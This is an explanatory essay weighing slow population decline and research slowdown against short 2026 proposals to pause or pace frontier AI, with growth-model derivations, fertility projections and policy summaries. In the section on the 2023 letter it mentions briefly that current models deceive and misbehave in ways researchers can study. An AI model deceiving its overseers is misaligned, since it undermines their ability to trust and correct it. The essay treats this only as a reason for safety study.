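# Slow population decline and short AI delays: how much does waiting cost?

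## What is being compared, and why do the timescales matter?

The world's population may begin to shrink during the coming century. Some economists expect progress to slow as a result, because fewer people would discover fewer of the ideas that raise living standards. Some supporters of artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that civilization needs AI to take over the work of discovery. Researchers, politicians and, recently, AI companies have proposed delaying frontier AI so that safety measures can catch up. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones.

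Populations shrink over generations, while most of the proposed AI delays last months or years. In the words of the article *Which matters more for the economy — babies or robots?*, "Demographers think in decades while technologists think in years." Whether a slow decline is a reason to avoid a short delay depends on how these timescales compare.

Delaying AI development became a practical question in the autumn of 2026. On September 12, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

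### The argument that civilization needs AI

The argument is that living standards depend on new ideas, that these ideas have come from a growing number of researchers, and that this number will stop growing, so AI must take over the work. Much of the theory comes from Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford University, although he treats AI as one of several possible remedies.

*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, a property that the economist Paul Romer made central to growth theory in 1990. A firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but a single vaccine design can protect billions of people. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

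Ideas come from people, so more researchers produce ideas faster. But ideas seem to get harder to find. Jones's favourite example is the computer chip. For decades the industry doubled the density of transistors every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If the rest of the economy works the same way, steady growth needs a research workforce that keeps expanding. Countries can expand it for a while by moving a larger share of their people into research, but that share has to level off eventually. After that, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

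Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, puts this into an equation:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the stock of knowledge and N is the number of people, all of whom, for simplicity, both work and come up with ideas. The other letters are positive constants. The important one is β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As knowledge accumulates, it takes more people to add another percent. Knowledge can grow at a steady rate only if N^λ grows at the same rate as A^β. If the population grows at a rate n, the long-run growth rate of knowledge is λn/β, so without population growth there is no lasting exponential growth. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model.

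In this model, if the population levels off, progress keeps slowing but knowledge still rises without limit. If the population instead shrinks at a steady rate, knowledge and income per person approach a ceiling while the number of people falls towards zero. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

Some researchers dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists their grounds: ideas may be getting cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or discoveries may have become less disruptive without research having become less efficient. The dispute matters mainly for a population that stops growing but doesn't shrink. If β is zero, meaning that ideas don't get harder to find, a constant population produces constant growth without help from machines. A shrinking population still faces a ceiling, though a higher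 one, because even easy discoveries need people to make them.

AI matters here because machines might do some of the discovering, in which case N would no longer have to count only people. *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, a seminar summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how, within similar models, automating research can speed up growth and a falling population can end it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI systems contribute as much research effort as humans do, a decade of rapid growth in that effort could bring more than 300 years' worth of technological progress at the usual pace, on assumptions it calls conservative.

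Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave a popular version in a podcast interview, *Marc Andreessen* (2026). He argued that after fifty years of slow technological change, and with population growth declining, people would be panicking about the economy if AI did not exist. Instead, he said, AI and robots are coming "precisely when we actually need them".

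Jones is more guarded. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) pointed out that electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived without lifting American growth above its long-run trend of about 2 percent a year. Perhaps each only kept the trend going, and AI will do the same for another fifty years. Jones leans towards expecting a larger effect over the next 25 years. But even if AI only sustained the trend, it would matter to the argument, because on this account growth would otherwise slow.

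### The reply from timescales

The simplest reply is that, even if all three steps are correct, the decline takes generations while a pause takes years, so the decline cannot make a short pause very harmful.

A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year, a rate Jones uses for illustration, loses about 2 percent of its people during a two-year pause. It would lose roughly the same number without the pause, because a new AI system is unlikely to raise the birth rate that quickly. The pause does mean that machines start making up for the missing researchers two years later. But the shortage builds up slowly. Jones puts the half-life of the approach to the ceiling at between 85 and about 250 years, depending on the model.

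This reply covers only the harm a delay would do because of population decline. If a decade of AI research could deliver three centuries of progress, a two-year delay would put off an enormous gain, even if every country's population were growing. People also die during any delay, some of them from diseases that more advanced science could cure. Someone can therefore think a pause very harmful without giving any weight to falling birth rates. The reply also rests on the assumption that the pause ends on schedule and that it will still be possible to build advanced AI afterwards.

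### Pause, slowdown and effective delay

A pause is a halt to building more capable AI systems, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A slowdown, which its supporters often call pacing, uses limits to make capabilities grow more slowly than they otherwise would. Public debate often blurs the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that set off the September endorsements, Anthropic head Dario Amodei (2026) states that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Two days later, Gardels (2026) discussed the same proposal as a "prudent pause" in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, does want a pause in the strict sense. Berkowitz describes a push to force one and to make the most advanced AI illegal. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing both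 infeasible and undesirable while still arguing for a slower pace.

Neither word specifies the effective delay, which is how much later a given AI capability will arrive. The effective delay can be shorter or longer than the measure that causes it. Suppose a city halts work on a new bridge for two years. If the steel was going to come a year late anyway, the halt may delay the opening by only one year. If the builders take other jobs and the city has to recruit a new crew, the halt may delay the opening by three years.

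The same thing can happen with AI, for different reasons. A company that postpones a training run can keep improving its methods and adding computer chips, then make up part of the lost time with a better run. If its rivals carry on, the capability may appear somewhere in the world on the original date, making the effective delay close to zero. A measure can also delay progress by more than its own length, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. Lotz reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier before it uses that model to improve future ones. Whether this wait delays progress by a full two weeks depends on how much the new model would have sped up the work in that time and how much the researchers can do with the old one.

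### Postponed and forfeited benefits

If the bridge opens two years late, in 2032 instead of 2030, most of the town still gets the full benefit, but later. Commuters wait two more years to start crossing, and a bridge built to stand for eighty years still carries eighty years of traffic.

A resident who dies in 2031, before the bridge opens, never crosses it. The same is true of a patient who dies but would have survived a shorter ambulance ride. Each has forfeited a benefit. A forfeited benefit is one that some people, or everyone, will never receive because of the delay. The whole town could forfeit the bridge too. If its main employer gives up waiting and moves away, the city may cancel the project, or finish it when few people have any reason to cross.

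So a delay can postpone a benefit for a community but deny it altogether to some of its members. Medicine offers the clearest examples. Amodei mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. Everyone who fell ill afterwards could have the cure, but it came too late for those who had already died. No AI policy caused that loss, but it shows why a delay of a few years can matter greatly to people now alive, even if it makes little difference in the history of medicine.

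The argument from population decline mostly concerns the community. It is about whether knowledge and living standards keep rising over the very long run. A short delay threatens that only if something irreversible happens in the meantime, as when the employer leaves town.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

The debate involves three separate questions: whether civilization needs AI at all, whether it needs AI by a certain date, and whether a delay would end on time. People often answer one and take the others as settled. Andreessen answers yes to the first two together when he remarks that AI is coming precisely when people need it. But a person can believe that civilization will eventually need AI and still see no harm in waiting ten years for it. Another might accept a pause that lasted two years but still oppose one because they doubt governments would ever lift it.

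Jones names other ways to keep research growing. China and India each have as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and many more of them could join the search for ideas. Women made up 12 percent of American inventors in 2020, up from 4 percent in 1976, which suggests that much talent still goes unused. These reserves can last for decades, but they run out once all the talent is employed. A more recent growth model, *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), allows productivity and output to outpace a declining population if research is productive enough. This is a fairly weak result, because output can outpace the population while still falling, as long as it falls more slowly.

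A slow process may or may not have a point of no return, so the date has to be considered separately. Jones finds such a point in a version of the model where families choose how many children to have. If society waits too long to adopt the best policy on births, even an ideal planner can no longer steer it away from the Empty Planet. That deadline applies to policy on births, and showing that AI has one too would take a further argument. If it does, the time AI takes to change an economy also matters. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others. A society that needed the gains by 2080, for example, would then need the technology well before that. The same bottlenecks could also reduce the effect of a delay, if the gains depend on slow changes in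 factories, laboratories and laws that can go ahead in the meantime.

Whether a delay would end on time depends more on politics and institutions than on demography. The argument from timescales applies to a pause of a few years set against a decline that takes generations. It would not apply to a two-year pause that governments kept renewing for half a century. A pause that lasts until developers meet some condition has no end date, and even a voluntary postponement "until at least January" sets only the earliest date it could end. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to any coordinated slowdown. These obstacles could also end a delay early, before it had done any good, or keep it from starting.

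## How fast do population decline and the research slowdown unfold?

The world's population is still growing, and the global decline of 1 percent a year that Jones uses for illustration is still decades away. But some countries are already shrinking, and a society ages before it shrinks. Research has been slowing in another sense for much longer. Each researcher contributes far less to growth than in the past, a trend that began while populations were still growing quickly.

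### When the world's population will peak

The most widely used population projections come from the United Nations. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the latest edition in September 2026, puts the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier. The central projection rises from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The population would therefore shrink by about 1 percent in the first fifteen years or so of decline, as much as it shrinks in one year at Jones's illustrative rate.

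Such forecasts depend mostly on the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if today's birth rates for each age held throughout her life. A rate of about 2.1, called replacement fertility, keeps a population constant in the long run. According to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), the world rate has fallen from 5 in 1950 to 2.24 and should drop below 2.1 around 2050. The article's projections for 2050 range from 8.9 billion to more than 10 billion people, with fertility between 1.61 and 2.59.

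Other forecasters expect the peak sooner. MoneyWeek's *How the dearth of babies will affect the global economy* reported that in 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington put it around 2064, largely because it expected births to fall faster in sub-Saharan Africa. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick forecast an even earlier peak, of about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Their peak is three decades earlier than the UN's and 1.3 billion people lower.

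They also disagree with the UN about current fertility. Because more children die young in poor countries, they put the world's replacement rate nearer 2.2 than 2.1, and they think actual fertility is already close to that level. Recent birth records give them some support. Aris reports that 37 countries recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also fitted a statistical model to 236 countries to separate a shared worldwide trend from country-specific ones. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the shared trend peaked in 1978. Country-specific trends now account for most of the decline. Of these, 219 point downwards and none has levelled off.

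Forecasters disagree about whether the population will peak early. The US Census Bureau still expects about 10.2 billion people in 2060, according to Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026), a news report in Russian. The UN's estimate of the chance of a peak changed by 50 percentage points in ten years, so its central date for the peak deserves less confidence than its precision suggests.

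A recovery in births would delay the peak or soften the decline. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found no rebound wherever cohort birth rates, which count how many children women born in the same years have over their lifetimes, had fallen low. Policies to encourage births can change annual birth rates a good deal without much changing the lifetime total, for example if couples have the same children sooner. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say they do not know whether fertility will recover. They guess that it will stay near 1 child per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. The guess comes from their concluding remarks, which Sawyer (2026) copied to an email list in *New Paper*.

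These guesses affect how fast the population eventually declines. If fertility stays at 1.5, each generation is about 71 percent as large as the one before. With thirty years between generations, the population eventually shrinks by about 1.1 percent a year. At a fertility of 1.0, it shrinks by about 2.5 percent a year. Jones's 1 percent corresponds to a fertility of roughly 1.55. The United States, Britain and France are close to that now, at 1.5 to 1.6, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* Jones's illustration therefore describes a future in which the whole world has settled at the birth rates of today's rich countries. Geruso and Spears (2023) warn that the decline may be fast once it begins, and at the fertility rates considered here, each generation would be a quarter to a half smaller than the last.

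### Population momentum

More than two-thirds of humanity live in countries with fertility below replacement, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* Yet the world's population keeps growing, because the large generations born when birth rates were higher are now having children. Demographers call this population momentum. A population's age structure keeps it growing or shrinking for decades after fertility changes.

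Suppose a growing population has three age groups, each a generation wide: 100 children, 80 people of working age and 60 retired people. Fertility then drops to about 1.7 children per woman, which makes each new generation 80 percent as large as its parents'.

| | Children | Working age | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 60 | 240 |
| One generation later | 80 | 100 | 80 | 260 |
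| Two generations later | 64 | 80 | 100 | 244 |
| Three generations later | 51 | 64 | 80 | 195 |

The total population rises for a generation after fertility drops below replacement, and a generation later it is still slightly above its starting point. It doesn't shrink visibly until the third generation, and by then it is losing a fifth of its members each generation.

Momentum can also prolong a decline. If fertility returned to replacement after the second generation, the total would still fall from 244 to 208 and then to 192, because so few people would be left to become parents. A late recovery in births would therefore take decades to stop the decline. Even if AI persuaded couples to have more children, those extra children would not be old enough to do research for more than twenty years.

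Even large differences in fertility change population size little within one generation. The lowest and highest fertility rates in the IMF's range for 2050 differ by almost one child per woman, enough to separate a steep long-run decline from steady growth. After 25 years, the resulting populations would differ by only somewhat more than a billion people.

### Ageing comes before shrinking

The best objection to calling this trend slow is that it begins before the population peaks. In the table, the total population is almost the same two generations after the start, and the number of workers is exactly the same, but the number of retired people per 100 workers rises from 75 to 125. The workforce also falls more sharply than the total population, by a fifth compared with 6 percent between the first and second generations.

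East Asia has reached this stage. People aged 65 and over make up almost 30 percent of Japan's population, more than a fifth of South Korea's and roughly 15 percent of China's. Japan's population has been shrinking for 15 years and China's for four, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* Japan's working-age population began to fall earlier, in the mid-1990s. Births in Japan have dropped for ten years in a row, Aris notes.

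Fertility in South Korea has risen for two years running, but only to about 0.8 children per woman. If it stayed there, 100 people of one generation would have about 38 children and 15 grandchildren. China's rate is about 1.0, low enough to make each generation less than half the size of the one before. The UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*. That is an average decline of about 1 percent a year, close to the rate in Jones's illustration.

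Money alone has not reversed the trend. Singapore, one of the richest countries in Asia, has set aside nearly S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year. Its fertility rate fell from 1.24 a decade ago to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. This year 21 percent of its people are over 65.

The rest of the world will follow. Vesti.az reports that the US Census Bureau expects the number of people over 65 to grow from 852 million in 2025 to 2 billion by 2060. That is an increase of about 2.5 percent a year, faster than any plausible decline in the world's total population, and it leaves fewer workers to support each pensioner. This is one of the safer forecasts in demography because everyone who will be over 65 in 2060 is already alive. In an interview with Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Fernández-Villaverde explains why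 the world has probably passed "peak child", the point when the number of children alive is at its highest. If so, the number of young adults entering the workforce will peak around the middle of the century or before, even if the UN is right that the total population will not peak by then.

The strength of the objection depends on what a society wants AI for. If it wants machines to make up for missing carers, builders and taxpayers, then South Korea and Japan could use them now and are worse off for each year without them. The argument that progress will run out depends instead on how many people worldwide make discoveries, because countries can share ideas in a way they can't share carers.

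Ageing can also make progress look slower than it is. According to a Hoover Institution summary of *The Wealth of Working Nations*, by Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao, ageing has made growth per person diverge from growth per working-age adult. When more people retire, output per person can stagnate while each worker produces more every year. More research would not undo that effect, although more productive workers could offset it.

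### How quickly research has become harder

Growth from new ideas equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the rate of technological progress per researcher. If the number of researchers rises while growth stays flat, research productivity must have fallen. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) used this identity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* to test the assumption in many growth models that research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can produce steady growth forever.

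In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research output for the American economy as a whole by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labour and machinery do not explain. They measured research input by dividing investment in research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, and it allows for the possibility that later recruits are less talented and lower paid.

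By this measure, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year, halving about every 14 years.

A national average could mislead if the economy simply has more kinds of product, each with its own steady team of researchers, so Bloom and colleagues also followed single technologies. For computer chips, they added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014. Jones's 18-fold increase in the effort behind each doubling of chip density comes from this work, and it means that research productivity in chips fell by 6.8 percent a year. Most of the uncertainty is about which spending to count. Their narrowest industry-wide measure gives an 8-fold increase and their broadest a 26-fold increase, so productivity clearly fell, though the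 size of the fall is open to argument.

Research productivity falls by about 5 percent a year in research on seeds, and at a similar rate in research on cancer and heart disease. The measurements for publicly traded companies are poorer, but they show an average decline of about 10 percent a year, with productivity falling in more than 85 percent of the firms.

The 5 percent annual decline in research productivity is a weaker reason for urgency about AI than it might seem, although it is much faster than any forecast decline in the world's population. Productivity here is growth divided by research effort, and most of its decline comes from the increase in effort. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, growth slowed by less than half while the number of researchers rose 23-fold. On the theory behind these measurements, productivity falls because each discovery makes the next one harder, not because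 time passes. If the research workforce stopped growing, discoveries would come more slowly and productivity would fall more slowly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so steeply because the industry expanded its research so much.

### What exactly has become harder?

Later researchers accept that research spending has risen much faster than growth, but they dispute the explanation. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separated the step of turning research into ideas from the step of turning ideas into growth, which Bloom and colleagues had measured together. They linked confidential census records to patents for all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, and counted patents as ideas.

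Patents per dollar of research rose over the period. When a firm increased its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent in the late 1970s and by 4.8 percent in the 2010s. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that link did not weaken. But the part of firms' growth that their patents and size do not explain declined. Fort and colleagues suggest this may be because firms now gain less from one another's ideas. They concede that patents cover only some ideas, and that the rest could be more important for growth and harder to find.

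Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reached a similar conclusion for American manufacturing. They estimate that the return on an additional dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s. They ask why managers did not notice and cut their budgets if research productivity inside firms was falling by 8 to 10 percent a year. They attribute slow growth to innovations becoming obsolete faster. VisiCalc, the personal-computer spreadsheet launched in 1979, soon faced more than 18 rivals, and Lotus, which introduced the dominant design in 1983, replaced it as market leader. A firm's research can therefore be very effective even though much of what the firm gains comes at another firm's expense. The evidence for faster obsolescence is mostly indirect, inferred from the high returns and from how firms react to their rivals' research.

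Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes the problem to the market, where ideas may have become harder to sell. Part of the disagreement is also about how to measure progress, as the OECD points out in its account of the debate. Suppose that a fixed team of plant breeders adds the same number of bushels to the corn yield every decade. In one sense their job has not become harder, but each addition is a smaller percentage of the total, and Bloom and colleagues measure percentages. They grant that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages are the right measure for anyone who wants living standards to keep growing at 2 percent a year, but they are less obviously right for asking whether science is running out of discoveries. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this evidence alongside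 complementary studies and mostly agrees with Bloom and colleagues.

The dispute affects how worrying a shrinking population is. If each discovery needs more people than the last, growth slows almost automatically once the research workforce stops growing. If the slowdown comes from weaker spillovers between firms, or from rules and market structure, governments might be able to speed up growth without more researchers. And if firms do a lot of research mainly to displace each other's products, a smaller research workforce would slow growth less than the simplest models imply.

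### What a shrinking population does to the stock of ideas

The growth equation from Jones also puts numbers on the decline. With λ set to 1, so that twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, it becomes

growth rate of A = α × N ÷ A^β

where A is again the stock of ideas and N the population. Suppose now that the population shrinks steadily at a rate η, so that N_t = N_0 × e^(−ηt). The growth rate of A is its yearly increase, dA/dt, divided by A. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A^β puts everything about ideas on the left and everything about people on the right:

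A^(β−1) × dA/dt = α × N_0 × e^(−ηt)

The left side is the rate at which A^β ÷ β changes. Adding up both sides from today to year t gives

(A_t^β − A_0^β) ÷ β = α × N_0 × (1 − e^(−ηt)) ÷ η

Dividing by A_0^β finishes the derivation, since α × N_0 ÷ A_0^β is simply today's growth rate, g_0:

(A_t ÷ A_0)^β = 1 + (β × g_0 ÷ η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))

The part that depends on population is (1 − e^(−ηt)) ÷ η. It measures all the research done up to year t, in years of work by today's population. If the population stays constant, it equals t, so fifty years yield fifty years of research. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, it comes to about 39 years of research after fifty years and 63 after a hundred. The total never reaches 100 years, however long the decline continues, so ideas approach a ceiling.

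Jones takes β = 3 from the case studies of Bloom and colleagues, and sets both g_0 and η at 1 percent. The table compares the resulting stock of ideas with the stock under two alternatives, a constant population and a research workforce that grows by 3 percent a year, the rate required in this model to keep growth at 1 percent. Today's stock is set to 1, and income per person changes in proportion to the stock.

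| Years from now | Researchers growing 3% a year | Constant population | Population shrinking 1% a year | Loss from shrinking, against constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.051 | 1.048 | 1.047 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.105 | 1.091 | 1.087 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 1.649 | 1.357 | 1.297 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 2.718 | 1.587 | 1.425 | 10.2% |
| In the limit | no limit | no limit | 1.587 | – |

After five years of decline, the world has about 0.1% fewer ideas than it would have had with a constant population. The loss starts small because the missing people accumulate year by year, and so do the ideas they would have had. Over short periods, the loss is therefore close to half of g_0 × η × t², so doubling the time roughly quadruples it.

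The five-year loss stays small even if population falls faster or ideas are not getting harder to find. If the whole world had China's fertility and ended up shrinking by 2.5 percent a year, the loss would be about 0.3 percent after five years and 9 percent after fifty. If ideas were not getting harder to find (β = 0), the loss would be 0.1 percent after five years, 10 percent after fifty and 31 percent after a hundred, because every missing researcher would have been more productive. So if the critics of Bloom and colleagues are right that research itself has not become less productive, population decline is worse in the long run but no more urgent in the short run.

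The table's other columns support a better argument for urgency. Most of the slowdown happens because the number of researchers stops growing, and that part would happen even if the population never shrank. With a constant population, the growth rate falls from 1 percent to 0.87 percent within five years and to half a percent within 33. After fifty years, ideas are 18 percent below the path of steady growth, four times the additional loss from a shrinking population. For anyone worried about stagnation, when the research workforce stops growing is therefore a more pressing concern than when the population starts to shrink.

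Jones's published half-lives for the approach to the ceiling, 85 to about 250 years, fit the paper's formula if the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. At the 1 percent rate considered here, the formula gives half-lives of 49 to 73 years if ideas get harder to find and 97 years if they do not. These are shorter than the published figures but still span two or three generations.

Jones does not offer the Empty Planet as a forecast, and his model leaves out forces that could make the outcome worse or better. It assumes that knowledge is never lost. If some were forgotten every year, living standards would eventually fall instead of levelling off. Jones cites Tasmania, where a small population lost technology over thousands of years, though the economist Michael Kremer, who discussed the case in 1993, thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole. The outcome could be better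 if groups with high birth rates came to make up more of the population, or if people kept moving to cities, where they may be more likely to invent things.

### When the decline would begin, and who could fill the gap

The calculation starts the decline today, which is too early for the world as a whole. The world's population starts to shrink in the 2080s in the UN's central projection, and in the late 2050s in Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's. The five-year loss of 0.1 percent would then come around 2090 in the first projection and around 2060 in the second. The model also counts everyone as a source of ideas from birth, but a child born in 2026 is unlikely to start a research career before the 2050s, and almost everyone who will be doing research in 2031 is already an adult.

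Assuming that the decline starts now is less of an overstatement if the world keeps relying on the same countries for most of its new ideas. Jones argues that living standards depend on the combined population of these countries, a group that may one day include the whole world but does not yet. The populations of Japan, China and much of Europe are already shrinking, and the fastest-growing populations are mostly in countries that do little research.

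Much therefore depends on how many more people can enter research and education. Rich countries got much of their past growth by drawing more people into both. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* cites an estimate from Jones's work that temporary sources like this account for 1.7 of the 2 percentage points by which American incomes have grown each year since the 1950s. If that is right, growth will be very slow once these sources run out, whether or not the population shrinks.

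The unused talent that Jones points to is still large. If American women, now 12 percent of the country's inventors, invented as often as men, there would be 76 percent more inventors, enough to offset 57 years of population decline at 1 percent a year. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have roughly 0.9 billion people, while China and India have more than 1.4 billion each. If China and India went from doing no research to doing as much per person as the richer countries, the research workforce would roughly quadruple, enough to offset about 140 years of the same decline. That is an upper limit, since China already does a great deal of research and is on course to lose half its people.

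These reserves of potential researchers could offset population decline until well into the next century, but they could sustain today's rate of growth for only a few decades because ideas keep getting harder to find. To hold growth at 1 percent a year with β = 3, the research workforce has to grow by 3 percent a year. If the population stayed constant, equality between male and female inventors would supply 19 years of that workforce growth, and quadrupling the workforce with researchers from China and India would supply about 46 years.

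## How long are the proposed delays, and how far would they move AI's arrival?

Proposals to delay frontier AI range from a two-week wait to a treaty with no end date. Some would stop nearly all progress while they lasted, and others would stop only one step of it.

### The six-month letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". According to *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, the letter called for an immediate pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Companies could have kept running their existing models during the pause, but none of the leading companies paused.

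Amodei thinks a six-month delay made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say how to use the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study. He compares the task to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so on this view six months now would be much more useful than six months then.

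### Waits of weeks or months

The shortest current proposals concern AI systems that help to build their successors. In November Amodei suggested a legal waiting period (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and the company could continue its research with older models in the meantime. Anthropic's 14-day trial is a voluntary version of the same rule.

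*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed design. The wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the wait ended, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90, since some faults in stronger models take longer to show up. Training would continue throughout. Blocking it too would leave better methods to pile up unused, which could cause a jump in capabilities afterwards.

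The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, had suggested something stricter in August. One option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Another would require them to spend, for example, 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on safety work that they publish, leaving 5 percent for everything else. The group also proposed pausing improvements to frontier models, but only until rules like these were ready.

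In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

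OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to push perplexity below a set level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version lasting at least a few months. They would welcome it but prefer other measures, partly because companies could game the number.

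The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September, does not propose a delay. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves.

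### A year or two, or until a condition is met

In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is the effective delay he hopes for, not the length of any rule. Anthropic could take only the first of the September plan's three steps alone, which is to give outside evaluators employee-like access to the companies. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. None of the steps has a set duration, and the first would not slow AI development by itself. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice, so supporters can claim benefits it might never deliver.

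Other proposed delays would end when a condition is met, not on a set date. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a pause by a single company. In his version, a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would announce that it had stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research too. It would define the pause in whatever way suited its own teams, move the affected staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if other companies didn't follow. An unsuccessful pause would therefore probably be short, though Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding.

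Irving was answering a post by the blogger Scott Alexander against a strategy called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause and objects to campaigners who focus mainly or only on getting individual companies to stop. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a later reply in which Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment.

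Under the fallback, which Alexander calls plan C, the more careful companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as they could, work on its safety, and release it just before the others caught up. The public might wait longer for the model, but the capability would arrive sooner. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) objects that this amounts to racing. The plan also limits the time for safety work to the length of the lead, which according to Amodei is rarely more than a few months among American companies.

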